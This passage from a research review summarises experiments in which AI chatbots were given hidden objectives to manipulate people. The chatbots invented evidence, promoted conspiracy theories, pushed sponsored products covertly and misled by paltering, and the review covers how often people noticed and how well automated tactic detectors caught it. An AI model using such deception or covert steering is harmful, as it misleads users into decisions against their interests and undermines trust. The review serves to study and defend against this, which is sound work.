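Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in only five of 12. On health and policy, people in India were more willing to sign a petition, seek advice or give money, although fewer of them grew much surer of their view. These tests pooled the conditions, so the differences may partly reflect how willing people in each country are to sign a petition at all. The differences are a good reason not to assume that a British result holds in India, but they don't show which population is more vulnerable to AI.

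### More tactics, similar results

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every AI reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other sources of information, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was explicitly steered to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate.

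More than tripling the share of manipulative replies made no detectable difference to any policy outcome. Across all three subjects, explicit steering was more effective than the covert goal alone in three of 12 comparisons, and those three measured beliefs rather than behavior. These results are the main basis for concluding that frequent manipulation does not consistently predict successful manipulation.

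The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge's accuracy, so the conclusion applies only to those. Explicit steering helped most in the health conversations, where 55% of people changed sides, compared with 41% without it. Because nobody counted the tactics there, manipulation may work on some topics and add little on others.

People were less likely to shift toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were each associated with more belief change. The tactics may not have caused these differences, because the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and the model chose when to use each tactic. For example, it may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting, in which case guilt would be associated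 with failure without causing it.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues looked for the same connection in ordinary requests for advice. Their framework and data set, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each person picked a question, such as "Should I start investing?", rated a related statement from 0 to 100 and discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. DISARM, a protective interface discussed later, builds on PUPPET.

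In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive. In a harmful version, it might encourage users to put more money into investments, even high-risk ones, while in a prosocial version it promoted something meant to benefit them. At each turn, the software gave the model three manipulative tactics, of which it could use one or none. In the other two conditions, the model gave balanced advice. In half of the conditions, the model also received a profile of the participant.

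People's ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. Shen and colleagues then scored every transcript with prompts from earlier research on detecting lies, manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation (−0.05 to 0.04) with the size of the shift. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in shift size.

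One weakness of this test is that it ignored the direction in which people's beliefs moved. If the assistant pushes Ruth towards the fixed account, a 20-point rise in her agreement counts the same as a 20-point fall caused by her distaste for the pushing. A detector could therefore be good at identifying conversations that pull people towards a hidden goal and still score near zero. Direction mattered in this experiment, since harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that a person would shift towards the harmful belief.

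The labels are also unreliable. When two trained people independently named the tactic in 98 turns, they chose the same label only 55% of the time. Random measurement errors weaken correlations, so poor detectors may partly explain the missing connection.

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, which looks far better than the detectors' results. But this test did take direction into account, and the starting rating is itself a clue because someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up. The best model's predictions were wrong by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have been wrong by 15.7 points, the average size of the shift, so the best model did only 1.4 points better even with the whole conversation to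 read.

### Fabricated evidence against real evidence

An experiment that assigns tactics at random can establish which ones work, whereas a correlation between tactics and outcomes can't. For *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) first collected 3,360 deceptive arguments written by 20 language models. Human and AI coders sorted the deceptions into eight strategies. Four misuse logic or evidence: information manipulation (inventing facts or selecting them misleadingly), logical fallacies, changing the subject, and exploiting uncertainty by challenging the other side to disprove a claim. Three target feelings or the wish to conform: emotional manipulation, appeals to social norms, and slanted framing. The last is the misuse of authority, such as a made-up quotation from a Nobel laureate.

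They then divided 602 people into ten groups of about 60. Eight groups each read messages that used one of the strategies, one group read messages that combined three of them, and a control group read arguments that relied only on facts. Everyone read ten messages on subjects such as lab-grown meat and self-driving cars, and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after each one. Five messages supported the reader's existing view and five opposed it.

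When a message opposed the reader's view, only two of the eight manipulation strategies changed opinions significantly more than the factual arguments did. Information manipulation moved readers in the intended direction 70% of the time, and exploiting uncertainty did so 57% of the time. Emotional manipulation, probably the kind most people think of first, was not significantly more effective than the factual arguments.

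These results fit the earlier evidence that AI persuades mainly by supplying information, since an invented statistic looks like a real one to a reader who can't check it. They are less decisive about the other six strategies, because a study with groups this small could have missed modest effects. Each strategy also appeared in only 20 texts, so some of the differences may come from how well those texts were written. Yeo and colleagues chose topics on which many people were neutral, where opinions should be easier to change.

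Opposing messages persuaded people less if they knew more about the topic or did better on a short test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which measures whether people reconsider their first thought. Trust in AI made no significant difference.

Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. One dismissed a figure as "too absurdly high" but thought the situation it described was still possible. Another doubted the figures in an argument for banning petrol cars, yet went from strongly opposing the ban to being neutral. People can evidently spot a dubious detail and still accept the conclusion it supports. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is, but if it were widespread, it would limit what fact-checking can do.

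### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims were generally more convincing than false ones, people would have some natural protection against manipulation, because an honest AI could offer better evidence than a dishonest one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true claims have this advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

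Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it, which had to be between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The experiment had no control group, but earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in belief after an unrelated chat.

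The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The model raised belief in the theories by 13.6 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against them, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which misled people just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. On average, then, arguing for the truth had no advantage in changing beliefs.

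The honest AI produced large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading AI tended to persuade many people that the theory might be partly true, while the honest AI persuaded a smaller number to give it up.

Truthful arguments also had more effect than misleading ones on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Misleading chats with Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised that share by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant.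 Nobody published their posts, but the result suggests that people are more careful about repeating a claim than about believing it.

People did not trust AI less after it misled them. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 points after misleading chats in the first experiment and by 0.37 after honest ones. People also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and its information as newer to them, and they rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased. The difference in trust is tiny, and in the second experiment it fell just short of statistical significance. In a pooled analysis in the same paper, trust and ratings were instead slightly higher after honest chats. It is safer to conclude that trust did not fall than that lying increases it.

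### Corrections and accuracy rules

For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues corrected the false beliefs before people left. They told everyone in the misleading condition that the AI might have used fabricated information, and then a new instance of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the earlier conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving it a few points below where it was before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the misleading chat and fell to 10 after the correction.

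This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came minutes later, from a source that had read the whole conversation and knew the first AI's instructions. Ruth would be unlikely to get such help before her account was locked for two years. The measurements also stop at the end of the session, so they can't show whether the false belief returned later.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They treat the results as exploratory because they did not preregister the experiment and compared it with separate groups from the earlier ones. The share of false claims among those the AI made for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and chats promoting the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points. Chats against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0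 points, about as much as before.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the misleading chats, the AI did not really argue for the theory, and often argued against it as it laid out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those chats. Where the AI did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as effective as the standard version, which implies that belief rose by seven to eight points. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that weaker arguments account for a little over half of the improvement, and the chats in which the AI did not really argue for the theory account for the rest.

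An AI could mislead people with mostly true statements by picking out suspicious facts, omitting the context that explained them, and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Psychologists call this paltering. In the most accurate quarter of the misleading chats, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Checking each sentence for accuracy can't rule out manipulation, because sentences that are each true may still mislead in combination.

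The fourth experiment suggests that built-in safeguards vary widely. It used four leading models with their default settings and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Claims for the AI's assigned side that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
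| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories. Among the three models that complied, those that made fewer false claims persuaded people more. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, but the result is another reason not to estimate how much people believed a model's lies by counting them.

### What a tactic detector can certify

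A tactic detector is most useful for comparisons. If the same detector flags 30.3% of replies under one set of instructions and 8.8% under another, the first set almost certainly produces more of the listed tactics. That difference matters to a developer even if the tactics persuaded nobody, because trying to frighten people into a decision is objectionable in itself.

A flag on a single reply is much weaker evidence. The Google DeepMind judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear-cut examples, and its other published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the clean ones. If ten in every 1,000 replies were manipulative, the judge would catch nine and also flag about 45 clean replies, so only about one flag in six would be right. On deliberately difficult examples, its accuracy was 57.3%, measured against labels from ordinary people. Experts agreed with the judge slightly more than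 with those people, but their agreement with the judge was barely above chance.

A low score doesn't show that a conversation was honest, either. None of the eight tactics on Google DeepMind's list covers leaving out an important fact, so the reply that hid Ruth's £180 charge without stating anything false could still score low. Catching the omission would require knowing the account's terms and recognising that a customer in Ruth's position would want to hear about the charge.

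Scoring the transcript alone can't show how much the manipulation changed what someone believed, so a company that wants to know whether its model has crossed a safety threshold for harmful influence has to test it on people. Ruth's bank, for example, could randomly give some customers the honest case for the account and others the manipulative one, then tell everyone about the charge and the bank's instructions. If customers in the second group cancelled much more often, their decisions probably depended on what the assistant concealed.

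## Testing whether people notice when a helpful assistant steers them

Ruth cannot see her bank's instructions to the assistant, so she has to judge its motives from the conversation. In several experiments, people in a similar position shopped, asked for advice or wrote with an AI that seemed helpful while it pursued another goal. In most of them, only a minority reported that anything was wrong. It is harder to say how good people are at noticing, because few of the researchers measured how often people would have accused an honest assistant.

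### Hits, false alarms and d′

To measure detection, the bank could randomly assign some customers to an assistant that pushes the fixed account and the rest to one with no sales instruction. After customers decide what to do with their savings, the bank would survey them on whether the advice seemed biased and, if so, what they think the assistant was promoting. A report of bias would count as a hit if the customer got the sales push, and as a false alarm if not.

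Suppose two banks run this test, with equal numbers of customers in each group, and get these results:

| Bank | Hits | False alarms | Accusations that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northbank | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Harbour | 22% | 5% | 81% | 0.9 |

Northbank's customers caught nearly three times as many of the sales pushes as Harbour's did, but they accused the honest assistant eight times as often. Harbour's customers were better at telling the two assistants apart, which is what d′ measures.

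The calculation assumes that a conversation leaves each customer with some amount of suspicion. Among customers of the honest assistant, these amounts form a bell curve, with most people near the middle. A sales push moves the whole curve towards greater suspicion. Customers report bias when their suspicion passes a certain threshold, and d′ is the distance between the middles of the two curves in standard deviations:

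d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 40% becomes −0.25. Northbank's d′ is therefore 0.25 + 0.25, or about 0.5. For Harbour, 22% becomes −0.77 and 5% becomes −1.64, so its d′ is about 0.9.

People can raise their hit rate just by lowering their threshold for suspicion. If Harbour put up posters warning that chatbots can be biased, its customers' hit rate might rise from 22% to 50%. But if their false alarm rate also rose from 5% to 19%, d′ would stay the same. Customers would be more suspicious but no better at spotting the sales push.

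Asking people about bias can also lower their threshold for reporting it. Ruth may not have thought about the assistant's motives until a survey asks whether it seemed biased, and then she may look back and find something. Researchers can measure how much suspicion the question itself creates by asking it of people the assistant didn't steer. They can also begin with an open question about how the conversation went and mention bias only afterwards. If they ask after Ruth decides, they can't tell whether she noticed the steering in time to act, but asking before might change her decision.

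### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked participants both whether they noticed bias and what they thought the system favoured. The 2,012 participants, all American eBook readers, each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software secretly treated a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, so someone choosing without any influence would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

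There were five groups of about 400 people:

- In the search group, sponsored books appeared at the top of the results without a label.
- In the neutral chat group, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but used the ordinary catalogue descriptions for every book.
- In the persuasion group, the chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books strongly and never to mention the sponsorship.
- In the labelled group, the chatbot made the same kind of sales pitch, but people got a warning at the start and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
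- In the subtle group, the chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books without arousing suspicion.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored | Combined detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
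| Subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Only people who reported bias had to name the books they thought the system favoured, and everyone else gets a zero in the combined score. In the persuasion group, 22.3% reported bias and scored an average of 80.1% on naming the books, which gives a combined score of 17.9%. (In some other rows the product doesn't exactly match the combined score, because the researchers averaged each column over the five chatbots.) Most people did not notice any bias, but those who did usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting. The scoring is lenient in that it doesn't penalise people for sponsored books they missed.

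All five groups saw some promotion, so the experiments don't provide a true false-alarm rate. The neutral chat is the closest substitute. If every report of bias there was a false alarm, d′ is about 0.5 for the persuasion group, with a margin of error of about 0.2. For the subtle group it is 0.2, too small to distinguish from zero. But some of those reports were probably correct, because the neutral chat did put sponsored books first, and people who reported bias named the sponsored books more often than chance would explain. If the real false-alarm rate were only 5%, d′ for the persuasion group would be about 0.9. Even 0.5 is above the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for lies, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

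Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported bias, which is surprising because they had been warned and could see the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot was arguing. The survey's wording could also explain the low figure. It asked whether people had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations, and a shopper who had read the labels could reasonably answer no if openly marked advertising didn't seem like bias to them. More than 39.9% may therefore have known which books were sponsored.

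The warning and labels did not clearly change what people chose, either. The labelled group took sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than the persuasion group. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the plausible range for the true difference ran from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so a modest benefit is still possible. The comparison was also not fully randomized, because the researchers recruited the persuasion group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February.

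The chatbot had much less influence when its sales pitch was subtle. Compared with the neutral chat, the ordinary pitch raised the share of shoppers who chose sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points, and the subtle pitch raised it by 13.8. Reports of bias rose by 11.7 and 4.0 points respectively. With both pitches, about three extra people chose a sponsored book for each extra person who reported bias, although the 4.0-point rise is small enough to be chance. These differences are a better guide than comparing 61.2% with 22.3%, because about a quarter of shoppers would have picked a sponsored book anyway.

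The chatbots' sales tactics may help explain why so few people noticed. Besides praising the sponsored book, the chatbots added caveats to its rivals or described them briefly and flatly. In the persuasion group, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Caveats and flat descriptions predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did, but the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so they may not have caused the choices. A shopper who sees one enthusiastic description and four lukewarm ones cannot know how warmly a neutral assistant would have described the other four. People also enjoyed the experience, which the persuasion group and the neutral chat group both rated 4.16 out of 5.

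### Learning about the steering afterwards

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and why, and offered them the same choice again.

| Group | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled | 38.8% | 33.8% |
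| Subtle | 38.2% | 33.0% |

In the persuasion group, five people switched from the dollar to the book, and 26 gave up their book for the dollar, about one in six of those who had wanted it. Just as many people gave up their book in the labelled group, although the labels had already identified the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues think the explanation may have given these people information that the labels had not, because it described the experiment as a study of AI manipulation.

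They also argue that the chatbots really convinced people, since most of those who had kept their book still wanted it after learning the truth. This evidence is limited because people could exchange the sponsored book only for a dollar, not for a different book. The results therefore don't show how many would have chosen another book if they had known about the sponsorship.

The stakes were also very low. More than 60% of people preferred a dollar to their book, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People have little reason to scrutinise advice about something they would give up for a dollar, and Ruth would presumably pay more attention to £8,000. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, which ruled out one of the easiest ways to check a recommendation.

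### What people mention without a prompt

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that included a group nobody was trying to steer. The 233 participants discussed imaginary decisions with GPT-4o, some about spending, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

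Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful fitness tracker, for example, might be cheap to buy but carry subscription fees that eventually exceeded the person's budget. People rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The researchers instructed the neutral assistant to act in the user's interest. They gave the manipulative assistant a hidden objective by telling it that it would earn 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular harmful option and none if the user preferred the good one. A third assistant had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics.

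| Type of advice | Assistant | Decisions that moved to a harmful option | People who found it helpful | People who mentioned a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden objective | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden objective | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
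| Emotional | Hidden objective and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The figures for harmful financial decisions come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden objective. The increase was about 33 points according to the results section and about 27 according to the abstract, which is a large effect either way. In both versions, a sizeable share of people also moved to a harmful option after talking to the neutral assistant, which was trying to help. Without the neutral group, all such decisions would have looked like successful manipulation.

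The last column shows how many people suggested in their written feedback, without being asked, that the assistant had a hidden motive. Not asking avoided planting the suspicion, and there were almost no false alarms. But this measure misses anyone who noticed and didn't write it down, so the true detection rates could be much higher than 13.2% or 28.9%.

The groups were also small, with about 40 people in each. The neutral financial group had no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, and d′ has no finite value when the rate is zero. In the emotional conversations, rates of 2.5% in the neutral group and 9.7% in the group with tactics would give a d′ of about 0.7, but those rates come from only one person and four people, respectively. Sabour and colleagues suggest that steering is harder to notice in emotional advice, but these numbers are too small to establish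 that.

They also take the helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. This doesn't follow, because Ruth could notice that the assistant was pushing the fixed account and still be glad that it explained how fixed accounts work. The ratings are also for whole groups, so they don't show how helpful the people who noticed found the assistant. In the financial group with only a hidden objective, 13.2% mentioned a hidden motive, and the same share, possibly the same people, did not find the assistant helpful.

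Adding the list of tactics did not lead more people to harmful options, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that frequent manipulation does not reliably mean successful manipulation. In the financial conversations, the tactics may have made the assistant's motive easier to notice. About 11 people mentioned a hidden motive when the assistant had the tactics, compared with about five when it had only the objective. The difference could be chance, but if it held up in a larger experiment, a manipulator would do better to give the AI only the objective.

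### Noticing the steering and following it anyway

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a much higher detection rate. In January 2024, 528 people in Britain chatted with a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The assistant subtly favoured *Norwegian Wood* with half of them and *Kafka on the Shore* with the other half. After chatting for up to ten minutes, everyone said which book they would buy.

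By comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that about 36% of people would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it. When a survey then asked whether the assistant had tried to influence them, 61% said yes, and 96.3% of those named the right book. Someone guessing between two books would be wrong half the time, so the 3.7% who were wrong imply that about 7% of those who said yes were guessing. That leaves roughly 57% of all participants who could tell which book the assistant was pushing, at least once asked.

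This rate is far above the 22.3% in the sponsored-book experiments, but that doesn't mean people have become worse at noticing since 2024. Werner and colleagues told all participants that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell certain books, which made the setting less cooperative. They also paid a bonus for correct answers about the steering, and with only two books, it was easy to see which one the assistant kept returning to.

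The experiment had no unsteered group. Werner and colleagues explain that choices made with a neutral assistant would fall somewhere between those of the two steered groups. That is reasonable for measuring influence, but it doesn't help measure detection. Because both groups had a steering assistant, the experiment can't show how many people would have accused a neutral one of steering them, especially after reading that it worked for a seller.

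People who noticed the steering were still significantly more likely to choose the book the assistant favoured. The effect looked larger among people who hadn't noticed, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.09).

This experiment can't show that noticing the steering offers little protection against it. People took the survey after making their choice, so some may have worked out what the assistant was doing only when the question made them think about it. The researchers also didn't decide at random who noticed, so people who paid closer attention may have been both better at spotting the steering and more interested in what the assistant had to say.

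Some researchers have inferred detection from people's choices instead of asking about it. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) describes a quiz in which visitors to two events received hints from the language model Llama 2, knowing that some could mislead them. The researchers counted a false hint as detected whenever a player chose a different answer from the one it suggested. By this measure, players missed 33.4% of 1,373 false hints. But a player who already knows that Earth is the planet with one moon will reject a hint that says Jupiter, whether or not they suspect deceit, so the measure captures resistance rather than detection.

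Quiz players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were less likely to reject false ones. They were also more likely to follow hints in general, by about the same amount, so they had probably become less suspicious overall, not worse at telling good hints from bad. Trusting a source with a good record is sensible, but an assistant's honest advice can make its later dishonest advice harder to catch.

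### Suggestions that appear while people write

In all these experiments, people knew they were getting advice. Someone using autocomplete may only want help finishing a sentence, and so has less reason to look for a motive. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

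*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, and the suggestions had a stronger effect than static text. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, which would be about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

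Most participants were unaware of the bias. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that three-quarters of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggestions. The remaining quarter did not necessarily detect the bias, since some people might also call balanced suggestions unreasonable or unbalanced. Calculating d′, a measure of how well people distinguish biased suggestions from balanced ones, would require ratings of balanced suggestions too.

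People may also fail to notice that their own opinion has changed, and Scientific American reports that this happened here. This is different from failing to notice the bias. A writer could see that every suggestion favours abolishing the death penalty and still believe that she had always supported abolition.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why such influence is hard to notice, based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. People normally write by searching their memory for something to say. With suggestions on the screen, they spent more of their effort judging and developing the AI's ideas. They did not notice its influence and felt fully in control. They did have some control, since they could reject any sentence they disliked, but they were choosing among points the AI had raised, and rejecting those points did not supply the arguments they might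 have thought of on their own.

This would also help explain why, in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people about the possible bias didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes, whether the warning came before or after the task. A writer who takes the warning seriously can check each suggestion and find nothing wrong with it, because the bias lies in which suggestions appear.

The later warning failed, but Costello and colleagues succeeded in correcting beliefs about conspiracy theories by using a second AI conversation to rebut the false claims each person had heard. Unlike the people in that study, who learned which claims to discard and why, the writers learned only that the assistant had been biased and had to work out for themselves which of their opinions it had changed.

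## Comparing AI as helper with AI as opponent

Most of the shoppers and writers in these experiments thought the AI was helping them. They would presumably have noticed more if they had thought it was working against them, since people read a rival's offer more closely than a friend's. Experiments with an openly hostile AI seem to support this, but they also used different tasks, feedback and questions, which may explain their results. Suspicion also makes people worse off when the AI is honest.

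### Four combinations of motive and belief

People can be wrong about what an AI is doing. Ruth may see her bank's assistant as an adviser or as a salesman, whether or not the bank told it to push the fixed account.

| | Ruth thinks it works for her | Ruth thinks it works against her |
|---|---|---|
| It works for her | Warranted trust: she follows honest advice and benefits. | Wrongful rejection: she takes honest advice for a sales pitch and loses £40 a year. |
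| It works against her | Covert steering: the reply hides the £180 charge and she doesn't look for it. | Open contest: she expects a sales pitch and reads the terms. |

The left-hand column is the cooperative setting and the right-hand column the adversarial one.

A researcher needs all four cells to tell whether suspicion improves detection, because the hits are in the bottom row and the false alarms are in the top row. Most experiments fill only one or two. Wrongful rejection is especially easy to overlook because people who turn down good advice rarely find out what they missed.

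### Why the same warning sign means different things

Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that the rate is available only until midnight. Some honest offers do expire, so imagine that such a deadline appears in 10% of honest conversations and 40% of manipulative ones. The sign is then four times likelier under manipulation. Bayes' rule gives the effect this should have on her suspicion:

odds of manipulation after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if manipulative ÷ chance of the sign if honest)

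Someone haggling with the bank might start with a suspicion of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The deadline raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Ruth trusts the assistant and starts at 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. The same deadline raises her odds to 8 to 98, or only about 7.5%.

Counting conversations gives the same answer. If 20 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative, the deadline appears in eight of those and in 98 of the 980 honest ones. Only eight of the 106 deadlines, about 8%, come from manipulative conversations, so Ruth isn't careless to carry on after seeing one. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability of manipulation to about 25%, and a third to 57%.

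Starting out more suspicious doesn't make the deadline better evidence, so it doesn't change d′. Suspicion can raise d′ only by prompting Ruth to collect better evidence, such as the account's terms.

Being quicker to accuse the assistant can still be worthwhile if manipulation is harmful enough. If Ruth left every conversation that involved a deadline, she would escape eight manipulative conversations in 1,000 and abandon 98 honest ones. That is worthwhile only if a manipulative conversation harms her more than about 12 times as much as an honest one helps her. The policy might make sense when a stranger asks her to transfer her life savings, but not when she is choosing a novel.

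### Changing the description but not the AI

The cleanest test would keep the AI the same and change only whether people think it is an ally or a rival. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that comes close to this. In it, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour (MIT News, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*). The researchers told some that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, others that it had no motives, and the rest that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

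Among people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed the description. So did 79% of those given a neutral description, but only 44% of those told it was malicious. The caring group also rated the chatbot's advice higher, although the groups differed only in the description they heard.

This chatbot had no hidden objective, so the experiment can't measure how well people detect one. But experiments that try to measure this could face the same problem: if most of the "adversarial" group still think the AI means well, comparing the groups will understate the effect of believing that it is hostile. People more readily accept being told that they are dealing with an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), only 9.2% of 2,227 players said they had doubted that the opponents labelled as AI were AI. A pleasant conversation can probably make people doubt a warning about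 bad motives, but it gives them no reason to doubt that they are talking to a machine.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) measured influence as well as impressions. Each of its 2,144 American participants held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' position over three rounds, with instructions to be persuasive and not to make up evidence.

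Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another saw a general notice that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The last group read the same warning along with facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message, 0.93 among those who saw the milder partisan warning, and 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced the persuasive effect by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice had no detectable effect, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that the AI was on the other side rather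 than the idea that it might be wrong.

People who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more, which looks like vigilance, although the AI they were arguing with had been told to stay truthful. If the economists are right, the warning mainly led people to reject claims that were true. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a deceptive AI, so the same warning might have protected people from lies more than it put them off the truth.

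No experiment appears to have tested both honest and manipulative versions of an AI under both friendly and hostile descriptions. The closest controlled tests are of intent disclosure, in which researchers tell some people what the AI is trying to do. Exposing an AI's methods may also change people's impressions of it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people whose interface pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics rated its advice as more biased than a control group did. Without an experiment that tests all four combinations, comparisons between games and shopping studies are only suggestive.

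### Turning down a trustworthy partner

People also reject good partners when nobody has warned them. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, ran a game in which two candidates competed for a "selector's" ten points. The selector could ask each candidate a question, then either keep the points or give them to one candidate, which tripled them to 30. That candidate then returned as many as they had decided to.

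Some candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, and in the first study the selectors didn't know this. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4, so a selector who could tell them apart should always have chosen a bot. The bots' messages were also about two and a half times as long, which could have helped selectors identify them. Yet when selectors invested, they chose a human 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

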